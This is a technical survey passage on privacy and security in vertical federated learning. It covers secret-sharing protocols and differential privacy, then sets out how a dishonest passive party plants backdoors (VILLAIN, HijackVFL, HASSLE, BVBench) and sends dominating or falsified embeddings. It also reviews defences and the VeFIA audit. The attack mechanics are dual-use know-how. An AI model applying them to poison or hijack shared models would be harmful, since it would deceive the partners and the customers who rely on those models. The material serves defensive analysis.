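A server on its own lacks one piece, so every value from 0 to 99 remains possible. Any two servers together have all three pieces and can read everything, including the labels, so the guarantee depends on an honest majority.

If each server held only one piece, all three would have to collude to recover the secret. Giving each server two pieces makes multiplication faster. Multiplying two shared numbers means multiplying each piece of one by each piece of the other, which gives nine products. For each product, at least one server already holds both pieces, so the servers can do most of the work alone and exchange very little data.

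### Protection against all but one party

In *Privacy Preserving Vertical Federated Learning for Tree-based Models*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2020) argue that it is often hard to ensure that outside servers don't collude and to convince every participant that they don't. Their system, Pivot, uses no outside servers. It splits the secret key among all the parties, and decryption requires every one of them. Even if all but one collude, they can't decrypt the honest party's messages. This requirement also means that nobody can decrypt anything if one party drops out.

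Pivot combines Paillier encryption with secret sharing. The clinic sends encrypted statistics about the labels, and the other parties use encrypted addition, which takes little computation, to compute totals for their possible tests. The parties then convert the totals into shares for operations Paillier doesn't support, such as division and comparison. They reveal only the best test. The version that publishes the whole tree trained up to 37.5 times as fast as a system that did everything on shares. An enhanced version that hides parts of the tree was up to 4.5 times as fast.

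*Privet* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) also avoids outside servers and splits values into shares held by the participants. If each participant holds one share and recovering a value takes all of them, a group of all but one participant learns nothing from its shares. Privet trains decision tables, which are trees that apply the same test at every node of a level. Their shape is fixed in advance, so the sequence of operations doesn't depend on the data. Privet also hides the gradient sums that SecureBoost reveals to the active party.

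| System | Collusion it withstands | What it still reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with a coordinator | None that includes the coordinator | Each party's batch gradients |
| *PBM-VFL* | Assumes there is none | A noisy sum of embeddings for every record |
| Three-server protocols | One corrupt server | A noisy top model and, in one version, noisy batch gradients |
| Pivot | All but one party | The tree, or only the feature tested at each node |
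| Privet | All but one party, if reading a value takes every share | Each party's own part of the model, and the predictions |

Such strong guarantees are uncommon. In *SoK*, Chatel, Pyrgelis and colleagues (2021) reviewed 103 papers on private collaborative training of tree models, in both vertical and horizontal settings. They found that efficient solutions often leak some information, and that the few that protect the whole process don't suit every situation.

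### What three servers cost

Jin and colleagues tested their protocols on one laptop with a simulated fast local network. Two parties, each with a pre-trained bottom model, classified CIFAR-10 photos in batches of 128.

| Protocol | Time per batch | Data sent per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen bottom models, secret shuffling | 14.9 s | 474 MB |
| Frozen bottom models, fixed order | 14.6 s | 454 MB |
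| Bottom models also trained | 132.8 s | 6,221 MB |

They report that shuffling adds about 97 seconds to each pass through the data, which implies about 313 batches per pass. Twenty passes would take about 25 hours with frozen bottom models and nearly ten days if the parties also trained them. These times exclude generating the random numbers that the servers prepare in advance.

The top model was also as small as possible, with a single layer. The protocols avoid the overhead of training everything on shares by having the parties run their much larger bottom models unencrypted on their own machines. Training the bottom models raised accuracy by only 0.3 to 2.7 percentage points in these tests and took nine times as long to run.

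### What the result of a secure computation reveals

Wu, Cai and colleagues use the standard definition of security, which compares the protocol with an imaginary trusted party that collects everyone's data, does the computation and returns only the agreed output. A protocol is secure if colluding parties learn nothing from it beyond their own data and that output. The definition does not limit what they can infer from the output. Luo and colleagues assumed that cryptography hid everything except the finished model and its predictions, and recovered the bank's features from those.

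Pivot's published tree can also leak labels to colluding parties. Suppose a leaf predicts that patients won't pay. If the colluding parties own all the features tested on the way to that leaf, they can work out which patients reach it and probably infer their labels. The enhanced version keeps the thresholds and leaf labels secret for this reason, but it still has to reveal the predictions.

Differential privacy limits what the output reveals by adding noise. In *PBM-VFL*, each party replaces every entry of its embedding with the number of heads in b tosses of a biased coin. For an entry x between −C and C, the chance of heads is

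p = 1/2 + βx/C

where β is at most 1/4. The parties add up their counts with masks, so that the active party learns only the total, and it estimates the true sum as

C/(βb) × (total heads − bM/2)

where M is the number of parties. Take C = 1, β = 0.25 and b = 16. If the bank's entry is 0.8, the pharmacy's 0.4 and the clinic's −0.2, their chances of heads are 0.70, 0.60 and 0.45. On average they get 28 heads in total, which gives the correct sum of 1.0. If they happen to get 12, 10 and 8, the estimate is 1.5.

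The noise still gives some protection if the others collude. The clinic and the pharmacy can subtract their 10 and 8 and find that the bank got 12 heads, which suggests an entry of 1.0 instead of 0.8. But this also removes their own noise, so the standard error falls from about 0.87 to 0.5 and, by the paper's formula, the bank's privacy loss roughly triples. The loss also grows each time the parties use David's record.

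Tran and colleagues show why this problem is harder in vertical learning. In a comparable horizontal system, the output combines a whole batch, so the privacy loss per record is divided by the batch size. A vertical system reveals a noisy sum for each record, so the loss is not reduced this way. With batches of 100, the loss per record is at least 100 times the horizontal bound.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with four parties, each holding a quarter of every image, but didn't test any attacks. Without noise, the model took 21 passes to reach 80% training accuracy. With b = 16, it took 30 passes at β = 0.15, 41 at β = 0.1 and 442 at β = 0.05. With b = 8 and β = 0.05, it never reached 80%. They also report that the method cut traffic from 4,300 MB to as little as 345 MB. The first figure appears to be ten times too high, since their own cost formula gives about 410 MB without noise.

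Cryptography lets the parties add noise to a total instead of to each message, so differential privacy reduces accuracy less. Jin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with ε = 10. The model was 28% accurate after 100 passes when each party added noise to its own embeddings, and 74% accurate when the three servers added noise to the combined gradient. Without noise, it reached 90% after 20 passes.

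The noise also protected against membership inference by outsiders. Attacks on the unprotected model had an AUC of 0.68, where 0.5 is random guessing. With ε = 8, the AUC was at most 0.52. Secret sharing alone would have left it at about 0.68, because the servers would have computed the same model.

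## Backdoors planted by a party that breaks the protocol

Cryptography controls who can read an embedding, but it doesn't ensure that the embedding is genuine. The tracker maker in the first example computes its embeddings on its own machines, from data the insurer never sees, so it could send false ones for any customer, during training or later. How much this should worry the insurer depends on the tracker maker's reasons for following the protocol.

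### The case for assuming compliance

Hardy and colleagues relied on the parties' shared interest in an accurate model, and Jin and colleagues relied on the consequences of getting caught. Zheng and colleagues, who designed the tree system Privet, consider the semi-honest model reasonable because privacy regulations strictly control how each organisation behaves.

Privacy law mostly governs how companies handle personal data, though, and a false embedding needn't reveal any. A contract fits the problem better because it can require genuine embeddings, allow audits of the tracker maker's systems and set penalties. Such a contract and the risk to its reputation are good reasons to expect that the tracker maker won't adopt cheating as company policy.

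There is less reason to trust everyone with access to the tracker maker's systems than to trust the company itself. An employee might take money from an applicant, or an intruder might control the server that sends the embeddings, while the company believes it is complying. *Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues) suggests a similar motive, in which an attacker sells a service that changes the outcome of people's loan applications.

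They compare the situation to the Byzantine Generals Problem, in which some members of a network send false messages and the honest ones still have to agree. The classic solution needs more than three times as many generals as traitors. It works because all the loyal generals pass on the same order, so a false message stands out. In vertical learning, however, each party reports something different. The tracker maker is the only source of activity data, so the insurer has no second report to check it against.

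Jin and colleagues note that their protocols could use components that are secure against malicious parties. These would stop a corrupt server from falsifying the computation, but they wouldn't stop a party from submitting a false embedding, because a false embedding is still a valid input. Private set intersection has the same limitation, since an invented customer is a valid input there.

### How a passive party plants a backdoor

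Suppose someone at the tracker maker wants certain applicants to look like safe customers. The insurer's model has two classes, people who make large claims and people who don't, so the attacker's target class is "no large claim". The attack has three stages:

1. The attacker finds some training records that belong to the target class.
2. Whenever these records come up in training, it attaches the same trigger to them. The trigger can be a change to the features, before the bottom model runs, or a change to the finished embedding.
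3. Once the model is in service, it attaches the trigger to the embedding of any applicant it wants the insurer to accept.

To see why this works, suppose the embedding consists of a, which measures fitness, and b, which is normally 0. The insurer's top model computes a + wb and applies the sigmoid to get a probability of no large claim. An unfit applicant with a = −2 and b = 0 gets 12%.

The attacker triggers the backdoor by setting b to 1. In training, every record with b = 1 has no large claim, so increasing w reduces the loss of the insurer's model. If w reaches 5, the same applicant with the trigger gets a score of −2 + 5 = 3, or 95%. For everyone else, b is 0 and w has no effect, so accuracy tests don't reveal the backdoor.

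The first stage is the hard one because the attacker can't change the insurer's labels. It can only link the trigger to the target class by using records that belong to that class. If it attached the trigger to random records, b would carry no information about claims.

### What three attackers must know

*VILLAIN* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that starts from one record known to belong to the target class. The attacker also has to know which rows are in each batch, which it learns from the shared index. To find more target records, it sends the known record's embedding in place of another record's and checks whether the returned gradient grows. This check compares two gradients for the same row at different times, so it needs stable row numbers.

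VILLAIN adds its trigger to the embedding entries that vary most between records, where an addition is hardest to notice. The trigger repeats a pattern of two increases followed by two decreases, and by default each change is 0.4 times the average standard deviation of those entries. If that average is 0.5, the trigger turns (1.0, 0.3, −0.6, 0.8) into (1.2, 0.5, −0.8, 0.6). During training the attacker randomly leaves out some of the changes and varies their strength, so the top model doesn't depend on one exact pattern.

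With two parties and triggers on 1% of the embeddings, the attack produced the attacker's chosen prediction for 93% to 100% of triggered records across six datasets, including 98.7% on CIFAR-10 and 100% on a set of consumer credit records. Accuracy on records without the trigger hardly changed.

The attack's success rate fell as Bai and colleagues divided the features among more parties. On CIFAR-10 it was 98.6% with four parties, 65.6% with eight and 23.6% with sixteen. The attacker's share of the features seems to matter more than the number of parties. When Qiu and colleagues added parties but kept the attacker's share at 10%, their attacks worked better, probably because no single honest party dominated the prediction.

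Their attack, often called HijackVFL, needs more information than VILLAIN. They consider three cases:

- The attacker sees the predicted probabilities.
- The attacker sees the probabilities and also knows some records of the target class.
- The attacker sees no probabilities but knows the true labels of about 1% of the records, from all classes.

In the first case, the attacker trains honestly and cheats only later. In the other two, it also adds the same random noise to the embeddings of each of its known target records. On CIFAR-10, this meant altering the embeddings of only 50 of the 50,000 training images. The noise alone rarely changed predictions, but it made the top model more sensitive to the attacker's embeddings. When the attacker had half of each image and could see the probabilities, the noise raised the strongest attack's success rate from nearly 60% to over 90%.

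Qiu and colleagues argue that attackers can get predictions or labels. A passive party may see predictions because it uses them in its own decisions, or because the parties divide the profits according to how much each one's data contributed. To get labels, they suggest that a financial company could pose as an adviser and ask people about their loans at the target bank. They leave out the case where the attacker has neither, because none of their attacks would work.

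The attacker in *HASSLE* knows the number of classes and one record from the target class. It sends the same false embedding for each record it believes to be in that class. It also uses each gradient it gets back to adjust the embedding so that the model becomes more confident of the true label, which for these records is the target. It then scales the adjusted embedding to the average length of its ordinary embeddings and sends it in the next batch.

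The attacker also trains its bottom model on its own unlabelled data before joint training starts, so that the top model comes to rely on that bottom model. Few contracts would forbid this. It also improves the joint model, raising accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 47.4% to about 51.5%, so an insurer that monitors accuracy would have no reason to object.

| Attack | What the attacker must know | Success reported on CIFAR-10, two parties |
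|---|---|---|
| VILLAIN | One target record and the rows in each batch | 98.7% |
| HijackVFL | Predicted probabilities, some true labels, or both | Over 90% with both |
| *HASSLE* | The number of classes and one target record | Over 99% |

These figures come from the attacks' own designers, and a later test did not reproduce the first. When *HASSLE* tested VILLAIN on CIFAR-10 with a three-layer top model, only 15% of the records that VILLAIN picked out belonged to the target class. Bai and colleagues had reported 96%, and random picking would have given 10%. The gap is probably because a top model responds unpredictably to a swapped embedding, since it was never trained on that combination of inputs. Even when the attacker was given correct labels, VILLAIN's backdoor worked only 40% to 72% of the time, depending on when in training the attack began.

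### Nine attacks in a common setup

In August 2026, Zhao and colleagues published BVBench, a benchmark that runs nine backdoor attacks and eight defences under the same conditions. Models train for 50 epochs on every dataset with the same optimiser and learning rate, and datasets of the same type mostly share a model design. The attacks include VILLAIN and HijackVFL but not HASSLE. An earlier benchmark, VFLAIR (Zou, Gu and colleagues, 2024), covered many kinds of attack but only one targeted backdoor, the label replacement attack.

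Zhao and colleagues object to testing on images cut in half, because no two companies each hold half of the same photo. They kept CIFAR-10 for comparison with earlier work and added five datasets whose features come from naturally separate sources, such as different sensors. Two came from *MARS-VFL*, a benchmark whose creators attribute the shortage of realistic public data to privacy concerns. The five datasets cover satellite images, human movement (KUHAR), heart recordings (PTB-XL), vehicle sensors and web photos (NUSWIDE), but not credit or insurance.

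This table gives success rates for four of the nine attacks:

| Dataset | Parties | Classes | Chance | VILLAIN | HijackVFL | BackSplitVFL | LMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 10 | 10% | 9.99% | 64.12% | 88.04% | 92.04% |
| Satellite | 16 | 4 | 25% | 15.10% | 38.93% | 100.00% | 69.35% |
| KUHAR | 2 | 18 | 5.6% | 0.04% | 7.82% | 72.11% | 36.36% |
| PTB-XL | 3 | 5 | 20% | 26.34% | 28.75% | 98.84% | 58.30% |
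| Vehicle | 2 | 3 | 33.3% | 40.87% | 89.56% | 87.61% | 96.19% |
| NUSWIDE | 5 | 2 | 50% | 55.27% | 96.30% | 82.04% | 99.97% |

The chance column matters because the success rate also counts records that would have received the target prediction anyway. The benchmark weights every true class equally and averages over the possible targets, so a trigger with no effect should score about one divided by the number of classes. VILLAIN's 9.99% on CIFAR-10 therefore means the attack had no effect. LMP's 99.97% on NUSWIDE is a real success, but an attack with no effect can score 50% on that dataset.

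It is fairer to compare attacks by how much of the gap between chance and 100% they close than by their raw scores. The BAEVFL attack scored 69.95% on NUSWIDE and the PMP attack scored 42.46% on KUHAR, but both closed about 40% of the gap.

VILLAIN may have fallen from 98.7% to 9.99% on the same dataset because its trigger was too weak for the new system. Bai and colleagues had used a different optimiser, a higher learning rate, a deeper top model and embeddings with 64 entries instead of 512, while BVBench kept each attack's published settings where it could. An attacker who could see the results might have strengthened the trigger. But a real attacker usually gets no test results and has no say in the insurer's choice of optimiser, so this sensitivity to the training setup is a practical weakness.

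In Zhao and colleagues' tests, BackSplitVFL succeeded at least 72% of the time on all six datasets, so it may be an exception to their conclusion that no attack does consistently well across datasets. It reduced the joint model's accuracy by less than four points on five of the datasets and by nearly ten on Satellite. However, it needs several known target records, and it did much worse when the attacker planted a separate trigger for each class. With separate triggers on Satellite, it worked every time for the largest class and never for the others.

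Most attacks were strongest against the largest class. This helps the dishonest employee, because most people don't make large claims and the prediction an applicant would pay for is the common one. Some attacks also damaged the joint model so badly that an active party would notice. VILLAIN reduced accuracy on KUHAR from 63% to 12%. (Accuracy in this benchmark is an F1 score averaged over the classes, so that large classes don't dominate.)

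A backdoor's success often depended on the quality of the attacker's labels. Zhao and colleagues varied label quality in LFBA, an attack that infers most of its labels. On some datasets, making the labels 20% worse reduced the attack's success by more than 25%. On Satellite, however, the attack failed even with perfect labels, and they left explaining why to future work.

### Random seeds and timing

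Backdoors can also disappear and return during training. On the vehicle data, BAEVFL's success rate dropped from 100% to zero between one pass and the next, and was back at 100% two passes later. Changing the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the records, also changed the results greatly.

One possible reason is that the trigger pushed every record into a single class, and that class kept changing. BAEVFL's average on this dataset was 33.33%, which is what an attack would score if all its triggered records went to the same class whatever the target. Whatever the reason, the insurer decides when training stops, and the attacker can't tell whether the backdoor is working at that moment. In papers that report only the final model from one run, training may have happened to stop after a pass when the backdoor worked well.

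### Detecting triggered embeddings

Although the insurer can't interpret an embedding, it can check whether the numbers are unusual. Zhao and colleagues use a simple measure. For each embedding they take the size r of its largest entry and compute

S = min(1, 2(1 − F(r)))

where F(r) is the share of the same party's training embeddings whose largest entry is smaller. A typical embedding scores close to 1. If the largest entry exceeds 99% of the others, the score is 0.02.

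When an attack worked, this score separated triggered from honest embeddings almost perfectly, with an AUC close to 1. When an attack succeeded less than 20% of the time, the AUC was only 0.6 to 0.7. The insurer doesn't need labels for this, so it can also run the check on new applicants. BackSplitVFL limits the size of its triggered embeddings, but only to the largest values found among honest ones, which are rare.

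Even a detector with an AUC close to 1 can produce mostly false alarms when triggers are rare. Suppose 10,000 people apply and five of the embeddings contain triggers. If the insurer flags the most unusual 1%, it catches the five real cases along with 95 false alarms. That is manageable if staff can review flagged applications by hand, but not if the insurer rejects them automatically.

The finding may also not extend to attacks that avoid large values. *HASSLE* scales its false embedding to the average length, which should make a check on the largest entry much less effective. The insurer could instead test whether the embedding fits the embeddings the other parties send for the same person, which the attacker does not see.

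### Cooperating and competing attackers

Zhao and colleagues tested attacks by two of the five parties on NUSWIDE. Success rates were well above those of a single attacker when both attackers wanted the same prediction, but the attacks interfered with each other when they wanted different ones.

The first result matters more for the insurer because the tracker maker and the healthcare centre control more of the top model's input if they cooperate. A threat model that rules out collusion excludes this case. Bai and colleagues suggest that cooperating attackers could also pool their gradients to infer labels, but leave this to later work. *Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning* (2025) develops an attack for several adversaries that uses a generative model to make the triggered records resemble the target class, so the server has more difficulty telling their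 embeddings from genuine ones.

The second result is hard to generalise because NUSWIDE has only two classes, so two attackers who want different predictions must want opposite ones. If both send a trigger for the same person, at most one can succeed. Rival attackers might interfere less in a system with many classes, or if they target different people.

### Eight defences

Four of the defences in BVBench (VFLIP, VFLMonitor, UBD and GBD) were designed for vertical learning, and the other four are general measures that change the gradients or embeddings. A good defence must keep the model accurate on honest records, stop the trigger from working, and give triggered records the prediction they would have had without the trigger. These are the results on two datasets, averaged over all nine attacks. "Restored" is accuracy on triggered records.

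| Defence | KUHAR: accuracy | KUHAR: attack success | KUHAR: restored | Vehicle: accuracy | Vehicle: attack success | Vehicle: restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.81% | 20.48% | 27.20% | 83.70% | 73.68% | 35.66% |
| VFLIP | 0.31% | 6.18% | 0.32% | 22.44% | 33.62% | 21.30% |
| VFLMonitor | 26.17% | 7.11% | 16.18% | 62.52% | 29.03% | 31.79% |
| UBD | 50.58% | 21.50% | 28.45% | 83.13% | 72.05% | 31.56% |
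| GBD | 59.98% | 15.23% | 26.01% | 81.10% | 37.61% | 32.06% |
| Gradient pruning | 58.87% | 20.11% | 27.32% | 84.69% | 67.31% | 39.68% |
| Gradient noise | 40.94% | 15.68% | 22.16% | 82.71% | 57.22% | 53.69% |
| Embedding normalisation | 57.53% | 13.58% | 37.15% | 84.66% | 73.75% | 42.50% |
| Embedding dropout | 26.96% | 17.17% | 17.92% | 84.57% | 75.41% | 41.99% |

VFLIP reduced attack success on KUHAR more than any other defence, from 20.48% to 6.18%, but left the model with an accuracy of 0.31%. The model had probably stopped distinguishing between records. With 18 classes, a model that always gives the same answer has an accuracy of well under 1% on most datasets by this measure, and attacks on it succeed 5.6% of the time. The evidence is clearer on NUSWIDE, where the model's accuracy under VFLIP was 41.94% with or without triggers and attack success was exactly 50.00%, as one would expect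 if every record got the same answer.

This would also explain an odd result on Satellite, where VFLIP held attack success below 10% for three of the classes but raised it for the largest class. A model that assigns nearly every sample to the largest class would produce the same pattern even without a trigger.

VFLIP doesn't always fail this badly. When *HASSLE* tested VFLIP against the paper's own attack, the joint model lost less than seven points of accuracy on each of four datasets. Attack success fell to 2.5% on CIFAR-100 and 38.4% on CIFAR-10, but stayed near 90% on two others. Part of the difference is probably due to BVBench reusing a defence's CIFAR-10 settings for datasets that its published settings didn't cover. Zhao and colleagues hold that a practical defence should work on new tasks without tuning. But an insurer can measure accuracy on honest records without knowing anything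 about the attack, and it would turn off a defence that made its model useless.

GBD kept the model accurate and cut attack success on the vehicle data from 73.68% to 37.61%, which is near chance. But only 32% of the triggered records got the right prediction, so the insurer's dishonest applicant may no longer get the chosen result but will often get another wrong one.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that no defence manages all three tasks. Plain gradient noise on NUSWIDE comes closest. It lowered accuracy by about two points and attack success from 82.80% to 54.42%, which is close to chance. With this defence, accuracy was 71.56% on triggered records and 75.93% on honest ones. On the heart recordings, however, the same defence reduced the joint model's accuracy from 41.86% to 14.24%.

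The defences did little against two attackers with the same target. When the two had different targets, a defence could suppress one backdoor and make the other work better.

### The need for clean reference embeddings

All four specialised defences rely, explicitly or implicitly, on clean reference embeddings, which the active party knows to be honest, to learn what normal embeddings look like. Zhao and colleagues consider this requirement unrealistic and conclude that none of the four is practical.

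The insurer can't produce such a reference itself, because it has neither the tracker maker's data nor its bottom model. Every embedding it could use comes from the party it suspects. It might use embeddings from the start of training, before the attacker has found its target records, but the bottom model keeps changing, so these soon go out of date. An auditor could visit the tracker maker, run the finished bottom model on a sample of real records and compare the results with what the insurer received. That would give a clean reference if the auditor got the real records and model.

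However, the insurer may not need a perfectly clean reference. VILLAIN alters 1% of the attacker's embeddings and *HASSLE* as little as 2.5%, so almost all the training embeddings are still unaltered. The detection score in BVBench compares new embeddings with training embeddings. If that score works as well with the altered embeddings included, the insurer could at least detect the cruder attacks without outside help. Restoring the right prediction is harder because the insurer would have to estimate the unaltered embedding.

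### Whether a passive party knows the task

Zhao and colleagues propose a stricter threat model in which the attacker knows nothing about the task, including what the classes mean, how many there are, or how any record is labeled. They state that under this model "no existing attacks remain feasible".

All nine attacks need at least one target record or access to the model's predictions, so a threat model that rules out both rules out all nine by definition. *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning* (2023), which presents one of them, lists only the attacker's own data and the returned gradients as available to the attacker, but Zhao and colleagues found that the attack also needs one known target record. The BVBench experiments don't test whether the attacks fail without target records and predictions, because they gave each attacker the knowledge its attack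 assumes. LMP's results of 92.04% and 99.97% came from an attacker that already had several target records.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) objected in *A Practical Clean-Label Backdoor Attack with Limited Information in Vertical Federated Learning* that earlier attacks relied on extra information that is not readily available in practice. Newer attacks still have this problem. The attack in *Is the Trigger Essential?* (2026) uses no trigger, but the attacker still has to infer labels first.

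The claim depends on the assumption that passive parties don't know the task. The training protocol doesn't require the active party to disclose it, but the wider business arrangement is more likely to, because a company would want to know what it is agreeing to. EU data protection law also requires a specified purpose for processing personal data, so a tracker maker that contributes health data would normally have to know roughly what the data is for.

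An attacker can also infer the task from context, as a tracker maker probably could if its partner were an insurer. Bai and colleagues give credit evaluation and online advertising as the main uses of vertical learning, and in both, the active party's business suggests the label. The task would be harder to infer if the active party were a large bank that builds dozens of models, for fraud, marketing and staffing as well as credit.

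The attacker needs to know the task and also needs a record with the target label. VILLAIN and *HASSLE* require only one such record. As in model completion, the attacker could get it from staff, such as an employee who holds a policy with the insurer, has never made a claim and appears in the shared index. This is much harder when people don't know their own label, such as an internal risk grade or a suspicion of fraud.

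Attackers might also be able to plant a backdoor without a labelled record. Zhao and colleagues outline a method in which the attacker groups the training records by class without knowing what the classes are, plants a different trigger for each group, and finds out what each trigger does by trying it after the model is in service. Nobody has yet built a complete attack this way, and the weak results with several triggers at once suggest that it would be difficult. The attacker would also need to see some consequence of the prediction. For example, the tracker maker would need to learn whether the insurer accepted a particular applicant, which it could do by having an employee apply.

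## Dishonest behaviour when the model is used

Every prediction needs a new embedding from the tracker maker, so the insurer depends on the tracker maker's honesty for as long as the model is in use. A tracker maker that followed the protocol during training can send false embeddings months later, perhaps because it has a new owner or because an employee has taken a bribe.

The insurer's tests before launch don't help, because nothing is wrong with the model at that point. After launch, the insurer may take years to learn which applicants make large claims, so it may be slow to notice a fall in accuracy.

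Qiu and colleagues describe a simple replay attack. The attacker finds records that the model confidently assigns to the class the attacker wants, and saves its own embeddings for them. It later sends one of these in place of another person's embedding. The saved embedding looks normal on its own because it is genuine, but it describes the wrong person.

### Inputs that outweigh everyone else's data

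A replayed embedding can fail if the insurer's own data strongly support the opposite prediction. In *ADI*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2022) studied "adversarial dominating inputs", which determine the prediction whatever the other parties send.

Suppose the insurer's model adds two numbers and uses the sigmoid to turn the sum into a probability of no large claim. The insurer's number ranges from −3 to 3, and the tracker maker's normally ranges from −2 to 2. If the tracker maker sends 10, the sum is at least 7 and every applicant gets a probability above 99.9%. But a 10 would be easy to notice. If the tracker maker sends 2, the top of its normal range, the sum lies between −1 and 5, and the model accepts everyone except applicants whose insurer number is below −2. If few applicants are that risky, sending 2 dominates the result almost as well as sending 10.

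The formal definition uses variance. Let x* be the attacker's input, x_B the other parties' data and f the model's score for the target class. Then x* is dominating if

Var( f(x*, x_B) ) ≤ ε

where x_B varies over the other parties' normal data and ε is small. Pang and colleagues prove that such inputs exist for logistic regression and for neural networks split between parties. In experiments they use a simpler measure,

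r(x*) = (1/n) Σ_i [F(x*, x_B,i) = target]

where F is the predicted class, so r is the share of the other parties' records that end up with the target prediction. They count x* as dominating if r is at least 95%, or 99% in a stricter test.

The attacker knows which record each request concerns and sees the predictions, but doesn't know the other party's model. It also needs about 20 examples of the other party's data. Pang and colleagues suggest that it get these by conspiring with a few customers, who give it the same data they give the other party. The attacker then adjusts its own input against one example after another until the target prediction holds for nearly all of them. In a weaker version, it knows only the range of the other party's features and invents the examples.

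The attack was tested with two parties. The table shows the share of inputs that dominated at the 95% level when the attacker could change each feature only within its normal variation.

| Dataset | Unaltered records | Random inputs | Attack with examples | Attack with ranges only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web photos and text | 0% | 0% | 40.0% | 14.9% |
| Credit card | 25.0% | 52.7% | 54.1% | 54.0% |
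| Vehicle outlines | 0.9% | 10.5% | 87.1% | 57.2% |
| MNIST | 0.9% | 0% | 33.9% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.6% | 0% | 91.3% | 69.3% |

On the credit card data, the attack did barely better than random inputs. An average unaltered record already produced the same prediction with 82% of the other party's records, probably because most card holders pay their debts. The insurer's task is similarly imbalanced, so an attacker who wants the common prediction may hardly need a special method. The other datasets give better evidence that the method works. On MNIST, success fell from 33.9% to 4.9% under the stricter 99% test.

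The company itself can also profit from dominating inputs when partners are paid according to how much their data contributed. If the tracker maker's input determines the outcome, the healthcare centre's data appear to contribute nothing. Pang and colleagues estimated that two parties would earn about the same with normal inputs, but that an attacker using dominating inputs would take most of the reward.

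They tried several defences. Training the model on inputs altered by a standard attack made little difference. Retraining it on dominating inputs they had already found disabled 94.0% of those inputs on CIFAR-10 and 64.2% on MNIST, with almost no loss of accuracy. But they didn't test whether an attacker could find new dominating inputs. Retraining also gives the honest party's data more weight, which would make that party more dangerous if it later became dishonest.

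### What later attacks found

*VTarbel* criticises Pang and colleagues for assuming that the attacker has other parties' records and sees the model's outputs. In the basic exchange, the tracker maker has neither. The paper's own tests confirm that the attack is powerful when the attacker has this information and nobody checks the embeddings. On one ten-class dataset, 97.8% of records received the target prediction, compared with 10% without an attack.

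*VTarbel* gave the active party an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild honest embeddings and rebuilds unusual ones poorly. The system made no prediction when the rebuilding error was too large. This check sharply reduced the success of earlier attacks, in some cases to zero, because those attacks had pushed their inputs far outside the normal range.

The detector learns from embeddings that the passive party sent during training. *VTarbel* assumes that every party was honest at that stage, so the active party can use these embeddings as a clean reference, which defences against backdoors lack. Even so, an attack designed to evade detectors succeeded about 90% of the time in one test.

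The false embedding may also come from someone outside the federation. Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning*, studied an intruder who alters messages on their way to the server. The intruder can reach only some of the parties' connections and learns from experience which to attack. Across six datasets with 6 to 10 parties, the intruder made the model give the chosen prediction for 38% to 99% of records. Three defences reduced the success rate, but even the best, which uses an autoencoder to clean the embeddings, didn't stop every attack.

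The intruder could request up to 2,000 predictions per record. Yao and colleagues justify repeated requests by the need to resend lost messages, but an insurer could allow far fewer. Standard encryption that also detects altered messages should stop this intruder, but not a dishonest party.

### Auditing the computation

A passive party can send false embeddings that look normal. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* with a party that trains honestly, then alters its data and bottom model while keeping its embeddings close to the honest ones. It aims to make predictions wrong, not to force a particular class. When it altered every embedding, the joint model's accuracy fell by an average of 34.5 percentage points on four datasets. When half the embeddings were false, three existing detectors found only 29% of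 the false ones, and nearly half of the embeddings they flagged were honest.

Huang and colleagues therefore propose checking how the passive party produced its answer. Their framework, VeFIA, runs some of the computations a second time in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the machine's owner can't read or alter. They used Intel's version, SGX. With the insurer and the tracker maker, the audit would work like this:

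1. Before alignment, the protected area on the tracker maker's machine computes a hash of the data, which would change if the data changed, and stores it.
2. After training, the insurer tests the bottom model on records with known labels. If the accuracy is good enough, the protected area stores a hash of the model too.
3. When the insurer needs predictions, the tracker maker computes the embeddings on its ordinary hardware. The insurer secretly sends a random selection of the row numbers to the protected area.
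4. The protected area checks both hashes and runs the first layers of the bottom model on the selected records. A coordinator with faster hardware runs the remaining layers.
5. The insurer compares these results with the tracker maker's answers. A mismatch means that the tracker maker didn't run the agreed model on the stored data.

The insurer never sees the activity data. It receives a second copy of some embeddings and learns whether the copies match. The coordinator learns more, because it receives part of the bottom model and the output of the first layers. It might use these to reconstruct the tracker maker's features. To limit this risk, the parties train the model so that the output carries less information about the features. In tests with four reconstruction attacks, this training made the reconstructions 73% less similar to the original data on average and lowered accuracy by about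 half a percentage point.

Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle replace the trusted hardware. They let one party prove that it did a computation correctly without revealing its data. Huang and colleagues reject them as too slow for a service that has to answer many requests quickly.

### How many answers to check

Suppose the tracker maker alters 1% of its answers and the insurer checks 300 at random. Each check has a 99% chance of landing on an honest answer, so the chance of catching at least one false answer is

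1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

One mismatch is enough to reveal the cheating, but it doesn't identify the other false answers. If 100 of 10,000 answers are false, the 300 checks will find about three of them. Huang and colleagues intend a mismatch to be a reason to stop using the service, reclaim the fees and investigate further.

Random checks often miss rare fraud. If a dishonest employee alters only five of the 10,000 answers, 300 checks have about a 14% chance of finding any of them. For a 95% chance, the insurer would have to check about 4,500 answers. It could instead check large policies more often, as long as the tracker maker can't predict which ones will be checked.

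VeFIA sets the number of checks by speed. It checks as many answers as the slower trusted computation can handle while the ordinary one is running:

| Dataset | Predictions | Share checked | Share of false answers needed for 99.99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 21,969 | 34.4% | 0.11% |
| Card fraud | 170,589 | 39.6% | 0.01% |
| Medical images | 17,687 | 0.42% | 11.69% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15,000 | 0.35% | 16.15% |

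The two computations took within 1% of the same time, so the audit added almost no delay, though it keeps the protected area and the coordinator busy throughout. For image models, the trusted computation is so slow that VeFIA checks very few answers. On CIFAR-10 it checks about 52, which gives it only a 41% chance of catching a party that alters 1% of its answers.

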